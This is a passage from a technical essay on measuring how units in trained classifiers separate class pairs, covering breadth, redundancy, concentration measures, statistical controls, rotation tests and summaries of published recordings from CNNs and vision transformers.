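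Concentration needs a total for each unit. Rescale S to run from 0 to 1 by taking 2S − 1, and let w be the sum of these values over the pairs that the unit separates. Dividing each w by the layer's total gives the unit's share q. Two formulas then measure how unequal the shares are:

Effective number of units = exp(−Σ q ln q)

Gini coefficient = Σ (2i − n − 1) wᵢ / (n Σ wᵢ)

In the Gini formula, n is the number of units and i is a unit's rank by w, from smallest to largest. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all units have equal w and close to 1 when a few units have all of it. The effective number of units is the number of units with equal w that would give the same entropy.

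The layer described earlier, with ten one-class units and 90 that respond to every class alike, has an effective number of 10 and a Gini coefficient of 0.90. Adding 900 dead units leaves the effective number at 10 but raises the Gini coefficient to 0.99. Duplicating all 100 original units instead doubles the effective number to 20 but leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.90. Both measures are worth reporting because dead units and copies are common in trained networks.

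The measure leaves out pairs that a unit fails to separate because tiny chance differences add up. Suppose that in a layer of 512 units, ten units are perfect detectors, each for a different one of ten classes, and the other 502 respond at random. The ten detectors contribute 90 perfect scores. With 1,000 inputs per class, a random unit has an average S of about 0.51, because S can't fall below 0.5. On the rescaled range, the random units' 502 × 45 scores sum to about 465, roughly five times the detectors' total of 90. A sum over all pairs would therefore make this layer look highly distributed.

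Other researchers compute measures with similar names from different quantities. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) measures concentration by how unevenly neurons share a layer's activity, and redundancy by the average correlation between neurons. A unit that responds strongly to every input would dominate this concentration measure without separating any classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, scores neurons by the entropy of their activation across sound classes, which is low when a neuron activates for few classes. This measures how specific a neuron is, but less specific neurons do not always separate more class pairs. With four classes, a unit that is on for one, two, three or four of them has an entropy of 0, 1, 1.58 or 2 bits, but separates 3, 4, 3 or 0 pairs.

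The last summary compares class pairs rather than units. For each pair, it takes the k units with the highest S. The Jaccard overlap of two pairs' sets is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. An overlap of 1 means that both pairs have the same top k units.

### Pairs that share a class

A unit that detects only one class, like the cat unit described earlier, separates K − 1 pairs by making a single distinction. With 10 classes, it passes in nine of the table's 45 columns, even though it responds to only one class.

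Overlap scores have the same problem. Suppose ten classes have one detector each, and we pick the best two units for every pair of classes. The best units are the cat and dog detectors for cat–dog, and the cat and ship detectors for cat–ship. These two sets share one of three units, so their overlap is one third. Of the 990 ways to choose two of the 45 pairs, 360 share a class and the rest have no overlap. The average overlap is 0.12, even though no unit serves two unrelated distinctions.

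Restricting the comparison to disjoint pairs removes this effect. In the ten-detector layer, every one of the 630 combinations of two disjoint pairs has an overlap of 0. The same restriction gives a stricter version of breadth: the share of these combinations in which the unit separates both pairs. An on/off unit that is on for m of K classes separates both pairs in

2 × [m(m−1)/2] × [(K−m)(K−m−1)/2]

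combinations, because one must choose two classes from each side of the split and can match them up in two ways. The formula gives 0 for m = 1, so a unit passes only if there are at least two classes on each side. For ten classes, the share is 9% when the smaller side has two classes, 20% for three, 29% for four and 32% for five. Ordinary breadth is much less discriminating here, rising only from 20% to 56% between one class and five.

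For graded units, there is one more condition for counting reuse across two disjoint class pairs: the same activation threshold must separate both pairs. Suppose a unit has mean activations of 6, 3, 3 and 0 for classes A to D, with a spread of 1. It separates A from B and C from D, but only by distinguishing A from the rest and D from the rest. These distinctions need different thresholds, so the condition excludes the unit.

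### A worked example

Suppose a layer has five units and there are four classes, A to D. Every unit's activation has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the mean activations are as follows:

| Unit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Normally distributed activations make the arithmetic easier, but they are sometimes negative, so these are not ReLU units. Because the standard deviation is 1, d′ is the difference between two means. A difference of 3 gives S = Φ(3/√2) = 0.98, a difference of 1 gives 0.76, and no difference gives 0.50. A threshold of 0.9 on S corresponds to a difference of 1.81.

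| Unit | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 4/6 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 4/6 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3/6 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

The greedy curve starts with unit 1, which covers four pairs. Unit 2 adds the missing A–B and C–D, so the two units cover all six pairs. Units 3 and 4 together cover five pairs and miss B–C.

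Units 1 and 3 have similar breadths, at four and three pairs, but they differ on the disjoint-pair test. Four classes allow three combinations of disjoint pairs: A–B with C–D, A–C with B–D, and A–D with B–C. Unit 1 separates both pairs in the last two combinations, and unit 2 does so in the first and last. Units 3 and 4 score 0 because every pair that unit 3 separates includes A and every pair that unit 4 separates includes D.

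Two units are enough to cover all the pairs, but the separation is spread almost evenly across four of the five units. The shares of units 1 to 5 are 4/14, 4/14, 3/14, 3/14 and 0, which gives an effective number of 3.96 and a Gini coefficient of 0.26. Finding that a few units can cover every pair therefore doesn't show that a few units hold most of the separation.

A unit's breadth depends on the threshold. Unit 5 has some information about four pairs, but its breadth is 0. At a threshold of 0.75, its breadth would be 4/6, the same as that of units 1 and 2. Any result about breadth should therefore include a plot of breadth over a range of thresholds.

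*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduced Probeless, a ranking that needs no threshold. It scores each neuron by summing the absolute difference in its mean activation over all pairs of labels. In the example, units 1 to 5 score 12, 12, 9, 9 and 4. For an on/off unit, the score is the number of pairs it separates times the gap between on and off, so the ranking favours units that separate many pairs. The score also depends on the unit's scale. Multiplying all of unit 5's activations by ten would raise its score to 40 and put it first, even though it would separate the classes no better. Dividing each unit's activations by their within-class standard deviation removes this dependence on scale.

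### Selecting units and testing them

With enough units, some will score well by chance. For example, ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If 512 useless units have independent scores on 50 images from each of two classes, the best of them will typically have an S of about 0.69, which will fall to about 0.5 on new images. The remedy is to choose the units, their direction and the value of k on one part of the data, and score them on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same recommendation for neuron descriptions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), an otherwise careful study, used test AUC to choose how many features to give its classifiers, which it acknowledges as "a slight leakage of test data".

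The AUC can be tested for significance because it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard way to compare two groups by rank. Bykov and colleagues use this to compute a p-value for each of INVERT's descriptions. In one of their examples, a poor description of a neuron has a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's descriptions of that neuron have p-values below 0.005. However, INVERT chose those descriptions because they had the highest AUC on the same images, and the p-values are not adjusted for that search. *Localizing predictive concepts* also points out that INVERT does not correct for testing many units.

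Testing 23,040 scores at a 5% significance level would produce about 1,152 false positives if no unit separated any classes. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* applies it to every combination of neuron and concept in a model for tabular data, and the most salient and selective combination is then significant on two of four tasks. With 1,000 inputs per class, correcting for 23,040 scores raises the smallest significant S from about 0.53 to 0.56, so an S of 0.57 is significant even though the separation is weak. With 50 inputs per class, the smallest significant S rises from about 0.61 to 0.78. A threshold of 0.9 is above all of these values, so multiple testing matters mainly for studies with low thresholds or few inputs.

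Bonferroni treats every unit separately, but the units in a layer often carry nearly the same signal. *Localizing predictive concepts* therefore groups correlated units into a tree and tests from the top down. It tests the whole layer at the full significance level, then tests smaller groups, at stricter levels, only where the larger group passed. Each test below the top checks whether a group has information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer provides. Two identical units would each fail this test because the other already provides the same information, but they could pass as a group. The method builds the tree on one set of data and runs the tests on another.

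Another way to measure concentration is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the top k units of a ranking and see how quickly its accuracy rises with k. Antverg and Belinkov found that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. They compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in layers of two multilingual language models, over 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer for each model. Every ranking beat a random one, and every random one beat every reversed one, in only about half of the combinations. In many of the others, one type of probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than another type did with its own best ranking. A steep accuracy curve may therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. Comparisons of rankings should use the same probe throughout and include a random ranking.

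### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Neither data splitting nor significance tests can show that training produced the reuse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. It recommends running the complete analysis on many alternative networks that lack the mechanism in question, and comparing the results. With B such networks, the p-value is

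p = (1 + number of alternative networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The strictest simple comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture and random weights. In one of the paper's experiments, probes used activations from the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but on no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialized versions of the same model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain the information, most of which is already present in the input.

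The same could easily happen with class pairs. If ships usually appear against blue and frogs against green, random filters that respond to colour will separate the two. These filters might also have high breadth, since a random split of ten classes separates about half of the pairs. The informative measure is the trained layer's breadth, coverage or disjoint-pair reuse minus the untrained layer's.

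Shuffling the class labels of the inputs removes any connection between activations and classes, so it shows only how much separation sampling noise would produce. Nearly any network, including an untrained one, would show more separation than that.

A third comparison tests whether units complement each other. It keeps each unit's scores but shuffles the class names separately for each unit. This preserves each unit's breadth and shows what coverage and redundancy would be if the units' splits were independent. In the worked example, units 1 and 2 together cover all six pairs. Four classes can be split two against two in only three ways, and any two different splits cover every pair, so two random splits would do so two-thirds of the time. The full coverage is therefore not evidence that the units complement each other.

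### Copies and chance overlap

Near-identical units inflate redundancy and the effective number of units, and they can also hide reuse. If a layer has 33 copies of an animal unit, small random differences decide which copy ranks first for each class pair. The top-ranked units for cat–ship and dog–truck will usually differ, even though both pairs depend on the same signal. One solution is to group units whose activations correlate above some threshold, such as 0.9, and count each group once.

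*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* illustrates both the overlap test and the problem with copies in language models. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity predicts whether a model's answer is false, repeating the search on three question-answering datasets, which stand in for class pairs here. Out of 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a sparse probe selected ten for general trivia and eight for biomedical questions, and four were in both sets.

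The hypergeometric test gives the probability of an overlap at least this large if both sets were drawn at random. For sets of sizes k₁ and k₂ from n neurons, the expected overlap is k₁k₂/n, which here is 0.0002. The probability of sharing four or more neurons is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The trivia set also shared one neuron with the set of four from a dataset of web questions, which is still significant (p = 0.0001).

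A single shared neuron is significant because the comparison assumes that all 348,160 neurons were equally likely to be selected. If only 1,000 were active and varied enough for a probe to use, the probability of sharing at least one would be about 0.04. The four shared neurons would still be far more than expected by chance. A better test draws the random sets from units with similar activity, or from units that separate at least one pair.

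Cavus and colleagues also checked whether other neurons could replace the selected ones. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside their set. Resampling the training data changed the selection considerably, with average Jaccard overlaps between 0.45 and 0.69. The neurons selected for the biomedical and web-question datasets did not overlap, but a probe trained on either dataset still worked better than chance on the other. Sets with no neurons in common can therefore still carry a shared signal. Before concluding that two class pairs use different units, one should test whether each pair's units also separate the other pair.

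The number of units in a layer also affects how much overlap to expect by chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) studied a network that reconstructs speech from brain recordings of one person, who spoke, mimed or imagined the same sentences. They copied activations from one form of speech into the network's processing of another and ranked neurons by how often each one produced the largest improvement. They compared the top k neurons for two sources of activations and drew 1,000 random pairs of sets to estimate the overlap expected by chance.

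In the recurrent layer of 512 neurons, the overlap was five to eight times the chance level and settled at around 0.3 to 0.4. In the earlier convolutional layer of 64 neurons, it was at or below chance. Each layer needs its own baseline because the expected chance overlap between sets of 20 top neurons is about 0.19 in the layer of 64 but 0.02 in the layer of 512. An overlap of 0.19 would therefore be at chance in the small layer and about nine times chance in the large one. This study ranks neurons by their effect on the output rather than by how well they separate classes, but the baseline is calculated the same way for both rankings.

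### Rotating the layer

All of these measures assume that single units are worth measuring. The two versions of the tetrahedron under neural collapse give a reason to doubt this, since they differ only by a rotation. We can test whether a trained layer's own units are special by multiplying its activations by a random rotation matrix, so that each new "unit" is a random mixture of the original ones, and repeating the analysis. If the results hardly change, they describe the layer's overall geometry and don't depend on the choice of units.

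*Network Dissection* introduced this test for interpretability to compare two hypotheses. The first was that recognizable concepts appear in most directions, so single units have no special status. The second was that training aligns concepts with units. The researchers trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognize scenes and then rotated its last convolutional layer. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, which supports the second hypothesis. In an extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

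The activation function appears to be responsible. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the test in layers with no activation function, in a modified ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units in either network, and in ConvNeXt the number rose. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it gives individual units a role that arbitrary mixtures of units don't have. Unit-level reuse is therefore best measured just after an activation function.

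Average breadth is a poor statistic for the rotation test because it can stay almost the same while the distribution of scores changes. Suppose ten units each have a mean of 3 for their own class and 0 for the other nine, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each unit has a breadth of 20% at a threshold of 0.9, and after a random rotation the average breadth is still about 19%. Before the rotation, 20% of the scores are 0.98 and the rest are 0.5. Afterwards, only about 2% reach 0.98, most lie between 0.5 and 0.98, and some of the rotated units separate disjoint pairs. Comparing the full distributions or the disjoint-pair counts shows this difference.

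### What activations leave open

Separation scores can't show whether a model relies on a unit. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by shifting the activations of 50 highly ranked neurons from one value of a grammatical attribute towards another, such as from present to past tense, and checking whether the model predicted the same word in the other form. One of their three rankings, based on a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, found the best small sets of neurons for predicting the attribute. But it was generally less effective for changing the output than another ranking, Probeless, which did worse when probes were used to predict the attribute. The most informative neurons only partly overlapped with those the model used.

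For penultimate units, the output weights supply part of the missing information. The average contribution of unit u to the score gap between classes a and b is

(w_au − w_bu) × (μ_au − μ_bu)

where w_au is the weight from unit u to class a and μ_au is the unit's mean activation for class a. Either factor alone can mislead. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) analyses a network that sorts elliptic curves into two groups, rank 0 and rank 1. Of the 512 neurons in the layer it studied, the ten with the largest weights towards the output were all outside the top 100 by Fisher ratio, and the five with the largest weights together had no real effect on telling the groups apart.

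Even the product misses suppressors, such as the brightness unit described earlier, because their mean activation is the same for both classes. A pair with a redundancy of 0 may still be easy to separate by combining units that are each close to 0.5. Training a probe on all the layer's units at once shows whether it is.

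## What recordings of trained classifiers show

Researchers have seldom computed separation scores for every unit and class pair. More often, they have recorded which classes turn each unit on. If a unit is cleanly on or off for each class, that record determines which pairs it separates, so the record's usefulness depends on how cleanly real units respond.

### Units that are on for all or none of a class

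Davel and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. For each node, they measured the share of each class's images that turned it on. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 nodes, most nodes in the first two layers were on for some images from several classes. In deeper layers, a node was on for either virtually all the images in a class or none of them.

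To measure this, they listed the on/off patterns that a layer produces for all the images in one class. If n of the class's N images produce a given pattern, the layer's perplexity for that class is

perplexity = exp(−Σ (n/N) ln(n/N))

where the sum runs over the patterns. The perplexity is 1 if every image in the class produces the same pattern and N if every image produces its own. The test sets have about 1,000 images per class. Perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and, in large enough networks, close to 1 in the last few. It fell sharply in between, though more gradually for Fashion-MNIST than for the easier digits.

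A perplexity of 1 supports the on/off picture but does not measure breadth. Ten one-class units and four units with a dense binary code would both have a perplexity of 1 for all ten classes. The networks were also simple, and Davel and colleagues found that adding noise to training, for example through batch normalization (a common rescaling of activations), generally raised perplexity and made nodes less clear-cut.

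They also tested how well the on/off states predict the class by treating each node as a small classifier. In the discrete version, a node's evidence for each class is proportional to the share of that class's training images that put the node in the same state, on or off. The continuous version uses the distribution of the node's weighted sum before the ReLU, and a third version combines the two. Multiplying the evidence from all the nodes in a layer gives a prediction. In the first layer of a Fashion-MNIST network, the combined version was more accurate than either of the others. In the later layers, all three matched or slightly beat the network itself. They were also equally accurate there, so the exact size of an activation added almost nothing to knowing whether the node was on.

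*The Sign Code* extends this result to a much wider range of networks. Its test classifies each image by a vote among the training images whose signs in the last hidden layer differ from that image's signs in the fewest places. Across 540 wide, deep models spanning three architectures, four activation functions and three image datasets, this was about as accurate as the full network. Keeping only the signs lost more information in narrow or shallow networks. The models were far from neural collapse, so the result doesn't depend on the one-class arrangement that collapse can produce.

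However, a layer's signs can identify the class even if no single unit separates any pair well. Suppose each of 1,024 independent units is on for 70% of cats and 30% of dogs, or the reverse. Each unit's on/off state then has a separation score of 0.70. But two cats differ in about 430 signs, while a cat and a dog differ in about 594, and the standard deviation of each count is about 16. The signs together would therefore distinguish cats from dogs almost perfectly, even though every unit would score below a threshold of 0.9.

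In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) turned each layer's on/off patterns into a decision tree that classifies images. Each check in the tree tests whether a particular node is on. For an MNIST network with ten layers of 100 nodes, the first layer's tree had 4,682 checks on average and classified 89.6% of test images correctly. The trees for layers 7 to 10 had nine checks and reached about 97.8%, roughly the network's own accuracy.

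At most nine of a layer's 100 nodes are therefore enough to classify the digits. This shows coverage but not concentration, because many other sets of nodes might have done as well. Any tree with one endpoint for each of ten classes has nine questions, whether its nodes are broad or narrow. The choice of nodes also doesn't show which kind is more common, because the method picks whichever node most reduces the Gini index at each step. This index measures how mixed the classes are (it is not the Gini coefficient used for concentration). With ten equally weighted classes, every clean split reduces it from 0.9 to 0.8, whether the split is one against nine or five against five. The tree that Mouton and Davel show for the last layer contains both kinds of node. Node 66 is on only for the digit 0, and several others are on for multiple digits.

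### Older evidence on which classes share a unit

Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, compiled a much larger table of units and classes. They replaced the ReLU in AlexNet with a function that stays between 0 and 1, and added a training term that made it steeper until nearly all activations were 0 or 1. They then recorded how often images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes turned on each of the 4,096 units in the penultimate layer. Some units were on for every image in certain classes and off for every image in certain others, with mixed responses to the rest. One unit distinguished animals from artificial objects, and another distinguished dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Other units grouped classes with no obvious connection and seemed to respond to textures or simple shapes, judging from pictures of what activated them.

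Overall, 42% of the activations were 1. A unit that was always on for 420 of the 1,000 classes and always off for the rest would separate 420 × 580 = 243,600 pairs, or 49% of them. The true average was lower, because many classes gave mixed responses and units with more uneven splits separate fewer pairs. The training term also affected the result. As Wu and colleagues note, ordinary AlexNet activations are quite sparse. Their network's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 56.7% for the original, which shows that broad on/off units can support nearly the same accuracy, but not that ordinary training produces them.

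*Autoencoder Node Saliency* ranked nodes for four pairs of digits, and a different node came first for each pair: node 127 for 0 and 1, node 195 for 2 and 7, node 145 for 8 and 9, and node 234 for 4 and 9. This is only weak evidence against reuse. If ten nodes separated all four pairs equally well and their order were random, the four top nodes would all be different about half the time. The last two pairs are more informative because both include 9. A node that cleanly detected nines would have ranked near the top for both, but even the best node for 4 and 9 separated them poorly. The network probably had no such node, which is unsurprising because it was trained without labels.

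Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, asked instead whether all classes get an equal number of units. They trained small convolutional networks on three image datasets and assigned each unit to the class that activated it most, using the class selectivity score

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the unit's average activation over the other classes. In the Fashion-MNIST network, more than twice as many units preferred trousers as preferred pullovers. Classes that were easier to separate tended to have more units there (a correlation of 0.61 over ten classes, p = 0.06), but the correlations in the other two networks were only about 0.3.

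These counts can't measure reuse, because each unit is counted only for the class that activates it most, however many others also activate it. They are also hard to compare with counts of filters, because Meyes and colleagues treated every position in a filter's map as a separate neuron. As a result, 12,544 of their 17,280 neurons were positions in the first layer. The difference between trousers and pullovers may partly reflect where each garment appears in the picture.

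### Testing one filter at a time

The most detailed recordings come from a group led by the physicist Ido Kanter at Bar-Ilan University. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, studied VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the whole network, here on CIFAR-10.
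2. Freeze the layers up to the one of interest. Connect that layer directly to a new output layer with one output per class, and train only the new weights.
3. Set all the new weights to zero except those from a single filter.
4. Run the test images. For every pair of labels i and j, average the score that images of class i produce on output j. This gives a 10 × 10 table, which is then divided by its largest entry.
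5. Replace every entry above 0.3 with 1 and every other entry with 0. Reorder the labels so that the ones form square blocks along the diagonal.

Each block is a cluster, a set of labels in which images of any member raise the scores of all the members. Tzach and colleagues call the scores "output fields" and count any ones outside the blocks as noise. They averaged the results over four trained networks:

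| Layer | Filters | Accuracy of the new output layer | Clusters per filter | Average labels per cluster | Noise per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 72.5% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 128 | 85.2% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 256 | 93.1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 512 | 94% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 512 | 94% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

In layer 13, the last convolutional layer, 67% of filters had a cluster of three labels, 19% had two and 12% had four. Only 0.4% had a single label, although the one-class argument from neural collapse implies that every filter should. Cluster sizes were almost the same on the training images, so the sharing is not limited to new data.

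Each label appeared in about 150 of the 512 filters, as expected from an even spread. Tzach and colleagues explain the network's accuracy as a kind of vote. A photograph of a truck activates the 150 or so filters whose clusters include "truck". Each filter gives one vote to "truck" and one to each of two other labels. Those 300 other votes are spread over nine labels, or about 33 each, so "truck" wins easily. Dietterich and Bakiri's codes combine ambiguous answers similarly.

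### From clusters to class pairs

Suppose each filter in layer 13 is on for the labels in its cluster and off for the rest. A filter with three labels then separates 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 class pairs, a breadth of 47%. If all 512 filters had three labels, they would make 512 × 21 = 10,752 separations, a redundancy of about 239 filters per pair. The measured mix of cluster sizes gives about 20 pairs per filter and 232 filters per pair. If each filter had only one label, it would separate nine pairs, and the redundancy would be about 102 filters per pair.

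These filters would also use the same split for unrelated distinctions, since a three-label filter separates both pairs in a fifth of the possible choices of two pairs with no label in common.

Class separation would be spread almost evenly across the filters, because hardly any filter separates many more pairs than the average. With the measured mix of cluster sizes, the effective number of units is about 508 out of 512. However, this figure counts filters separately even when they divide the classes in the same way. Many must do so, because about 343 filters have clusters of three labels, and ten classes have only 120 different sets of three.

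The figure of 239 is an average over pairs. A filter doesn't separate two labels that are both in its cluster, so similar classes could have lower redundancy. If clusters were evenly mixed, any two labels would appear together in about 34 of them. If cats and dogs appeared together in twice as many, about 171 filters would still separate them. That number would reach zero only if every cluster containing either label also contained the other.

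Tzach and colleagues found that removing about 150 of the 512 filters at random left accuracy at about 94%. By the same estimate, the remaining 362 filters would include about 169 for the average pair. The result is also evidence against the network relying on a small set of filters that no others can replace, since removing 150 at random would remove about three of any ten. Networks trained from the start with about 350 filters in the last layer were equally accurate, and reducing the number towards 120 affected accuracy only slightly. AVGG-16, a variant of the network that pools its maps differently, needed only 100 filters.

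### How far the clusters can be trusted

All these estimates treat clusters of output fields as if they were class splits. For layer 13, it is possible to check how much this matters. Each filter there passes on one non-negative number per image, and the output layer has no biases. So before the scaling, the table's entry for images of class i and output j is just

μ_i × w_j

where μ_i is the filter's mean activation for class i and w_j is its weight to output j.

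A filter can be on for a class without supporting it. For example, a filter might be on for cats, dogs and ships but have a negative weight to "ship". Its cluster would then be cat and dog, even though its class split has three classes on one side. Ship images would still raise the scores for cat and dog, and those entries would count as noise. Any class with a mean activation above 30% of the filter's highest must either belong to the filter's cluster or produce at least one noise entry. Filters average 2.9 labels and 1.5 noise entries, so the average number of such classes is between 2.9 and 4.4. A filter that is on for four classes separates 24 pairs, so if anything the estimate of 21 is slightly low.

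The same formula shows that two of the reported findings result partly from the method. Tzach and colleagues found that a single filter in layer 13 selects the same output label whatever the input. This must happen because multiplying ten fixed weights by one positive number never changes which is largest. They also suggest that filters there have only one cluster each because training struggles to form several clusters while reducing noise. But if cat and ship were in separate clusters, μ_cat × w_cat and μ_ship × w_ship would both be above the threshold. The product of these two entries equals the product of the cross entries, μ_cat × w_ship and μ_ship × w_cat, so at least one cross entry would be above the threshold too. Separate clusters therefore can't appear without noise. A filter in layer 10 passes on four numbers per image, which removes this restriction, and filters there have 3.2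 clusters on average.

Averaging over images is a more serious weakness. A filter that outputs 4 for every cat has the same mean as one that outputs 10 for 40% of cats and is off for the rest. If both are always off for another class, the first separates cats from that class with a score of 1 and the second with a score of only 0.70. Davel and colleagues' results make it plausible that units in deep layers respond to all of a class's images or to none, but their networks were fully connected and their images were simpler than CIFAR-10's. Tzach and colleagues warn that the output fields for a particular image can differ greatly from the average. The figure of 239 is therefore best read as the number of filters whose average response distinguishes a pair, and the number that pass a strict threshold could be much smaller.

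The exact threshold seems to matter less, since layer 13 still had one cluster per filter and the least noise of the layers at any value from 0.3 to 0.6. But because the threshold is relative to each filter's own maximum, a filter with little influence counts as much as one with a lot. That is reasonable for measuring how well filters separate classes, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on them.

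VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after layer 13, so the new output layer uses the filters in a way the original network never did. VGG-6, a smaller network, has only one layer of weights after its last convolutional layer. The filters in that convolutional layer had 2.6 labels per cluster and more noise, at 3.1, so the sharing is not specific to layers in the middle of a network. But 12% of these filters had a single label, compared with 0.4% in VGG-16.

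### From ten classes to a thousand

*Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (Meir, Tzach and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to larger datasets. The next table covers the 1,280 filters in the last stage of EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network. The first five rows use from 10 to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and the last row uses ImageNet. The number of labels per filter is the average number of clusters times their average size. The last two columns follow from the same on/off assumption as before.

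| Classes | Labels per filter | Noise per filter | Breadth | Filters per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 32% | 407 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 21% | 264 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 13% | 162 |
| 60 | 3.1 | 21.4 | 10% | 128 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 7% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 1,058 | 3% | 39 |

The number of labels per filter rises much more slowly than the number of classes, so each filter separates a smaller share of the class pairs as the number of classes grows. On the larger datasets, a single filter still separates hundreds or thousands of pairs. Súkeník and colleagues' low-rank construction scales quite differently, with 28 labels per last-layer unit for 45 classes.

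The noise makes these estimates of breadth less reliable as the number of classes grows. In layer 13 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, most of the ones are inside clusters. On ImageNet, a typical filter has about 68 ones inside its clusters and more than 1,000 outside, so it may respond strongly to many classes that the clusters leave out. If all the ones formed a single square block, the block would contain about 34 classes, raising the breadth from 3% to nearly 7%. A block with more rows than columns would contain more classes.

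The amount of sharing also depends on the layer. For VGG-16 on all of CIFAR-100, Meir and colleagues found about 5 labels per filter in layer 10, with noise of 16, and about 13 in layer 13, with noise of 277. Accuracy was about 75% from either layer, so two layers can support the same decisions with very different amounts of sharing. They consider layers 11 to 13 redundant for such small images.

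They also checked whether scaling every filter to its own maximum had distorted the results. In layer 10, they added up the actual output fields instead of counting ones. For each label, the total from its clusters was still far larger than the noise (301 compared with 9.7 on average), so the pattern doesn't come only from giving weak filters the same weight as strong ones.

### Vision transformers

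Transformers process an image through repeated blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the image, and a feedforward part with a hidden layer. In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) applied the single-filter method to the nodes of a compact seven-block transformer trained on CIFAR-100 to 81% accuracy.

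The amount of sharing depended heavily on which units were measured. The 256 outputs of the last block averaged 14.6 labels each, with noise of 417. The 512 hidden units in that block's feedforward part averaged 2.2 labels each, with noise of 58. If these hidden units are on only for their own labels, each separates about 4% of the 4,950 class pairs, which is closer to the convolutional results.

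No activation function keeps the block's outputs from being negative, so they need a different interpretation. A node can be strongly positive for cats, with a positive weight to "cat", and strongly negative for trucks, with a negative weight to "truck". Multiplying activation by weight gives a positive result in both cases, so cat and truck both count among the node's labels even though the node separates them perfectly. The 14.6 labels therefore shouldn't be treated as one side of a class split. Skip connections also carry activations from earlier in the network into the outputs, and excluding these reduced the labels per node from about 15 to 8.

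The results are also more sensitive to the threshold than in VGG-16. Koresh and colleagues found stable results between 0.2 and 0.4. At much higher thresholds, the signal-to-noise ratio no longer rose steadily through the blocks, and labels no longer appeared equally often.

An experiment by Koresh and colleagues tested whether the clusters capture something useful. They kept only the weights from each node to the labels in its own clusters, which removed about 94% of the final layer's weights. After brief retraining, accuracy was about 77%, compared with 53% when they removed a similar share of weights at random and retrained. The cluster labels therefore identify many of the connections that matter for classification, although the surviving weights may have played a different role before retraining.

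Nodes in a transformer are also grouped into attention heads, and sharing looks different at that level. In the last block, 74 of the 100 labels appeared at least twice as often in one head's clusters as in those of any other head. The four heads accounted for 23, 15, 15 and 21 of these labels, and similar classes often fell in the same head. Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025), in *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, applied the method to whole heads instead of single nodes. At a threshold of 0.3, each head in the last block had about 37 labels, almost all in clusters of one. A head combines 64 nodes, so its table doesn't have the restriction that applies to a single filter, and the head can pick out individual classes even though each of its nodes responds to several.

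## What happens when units are removed or kept

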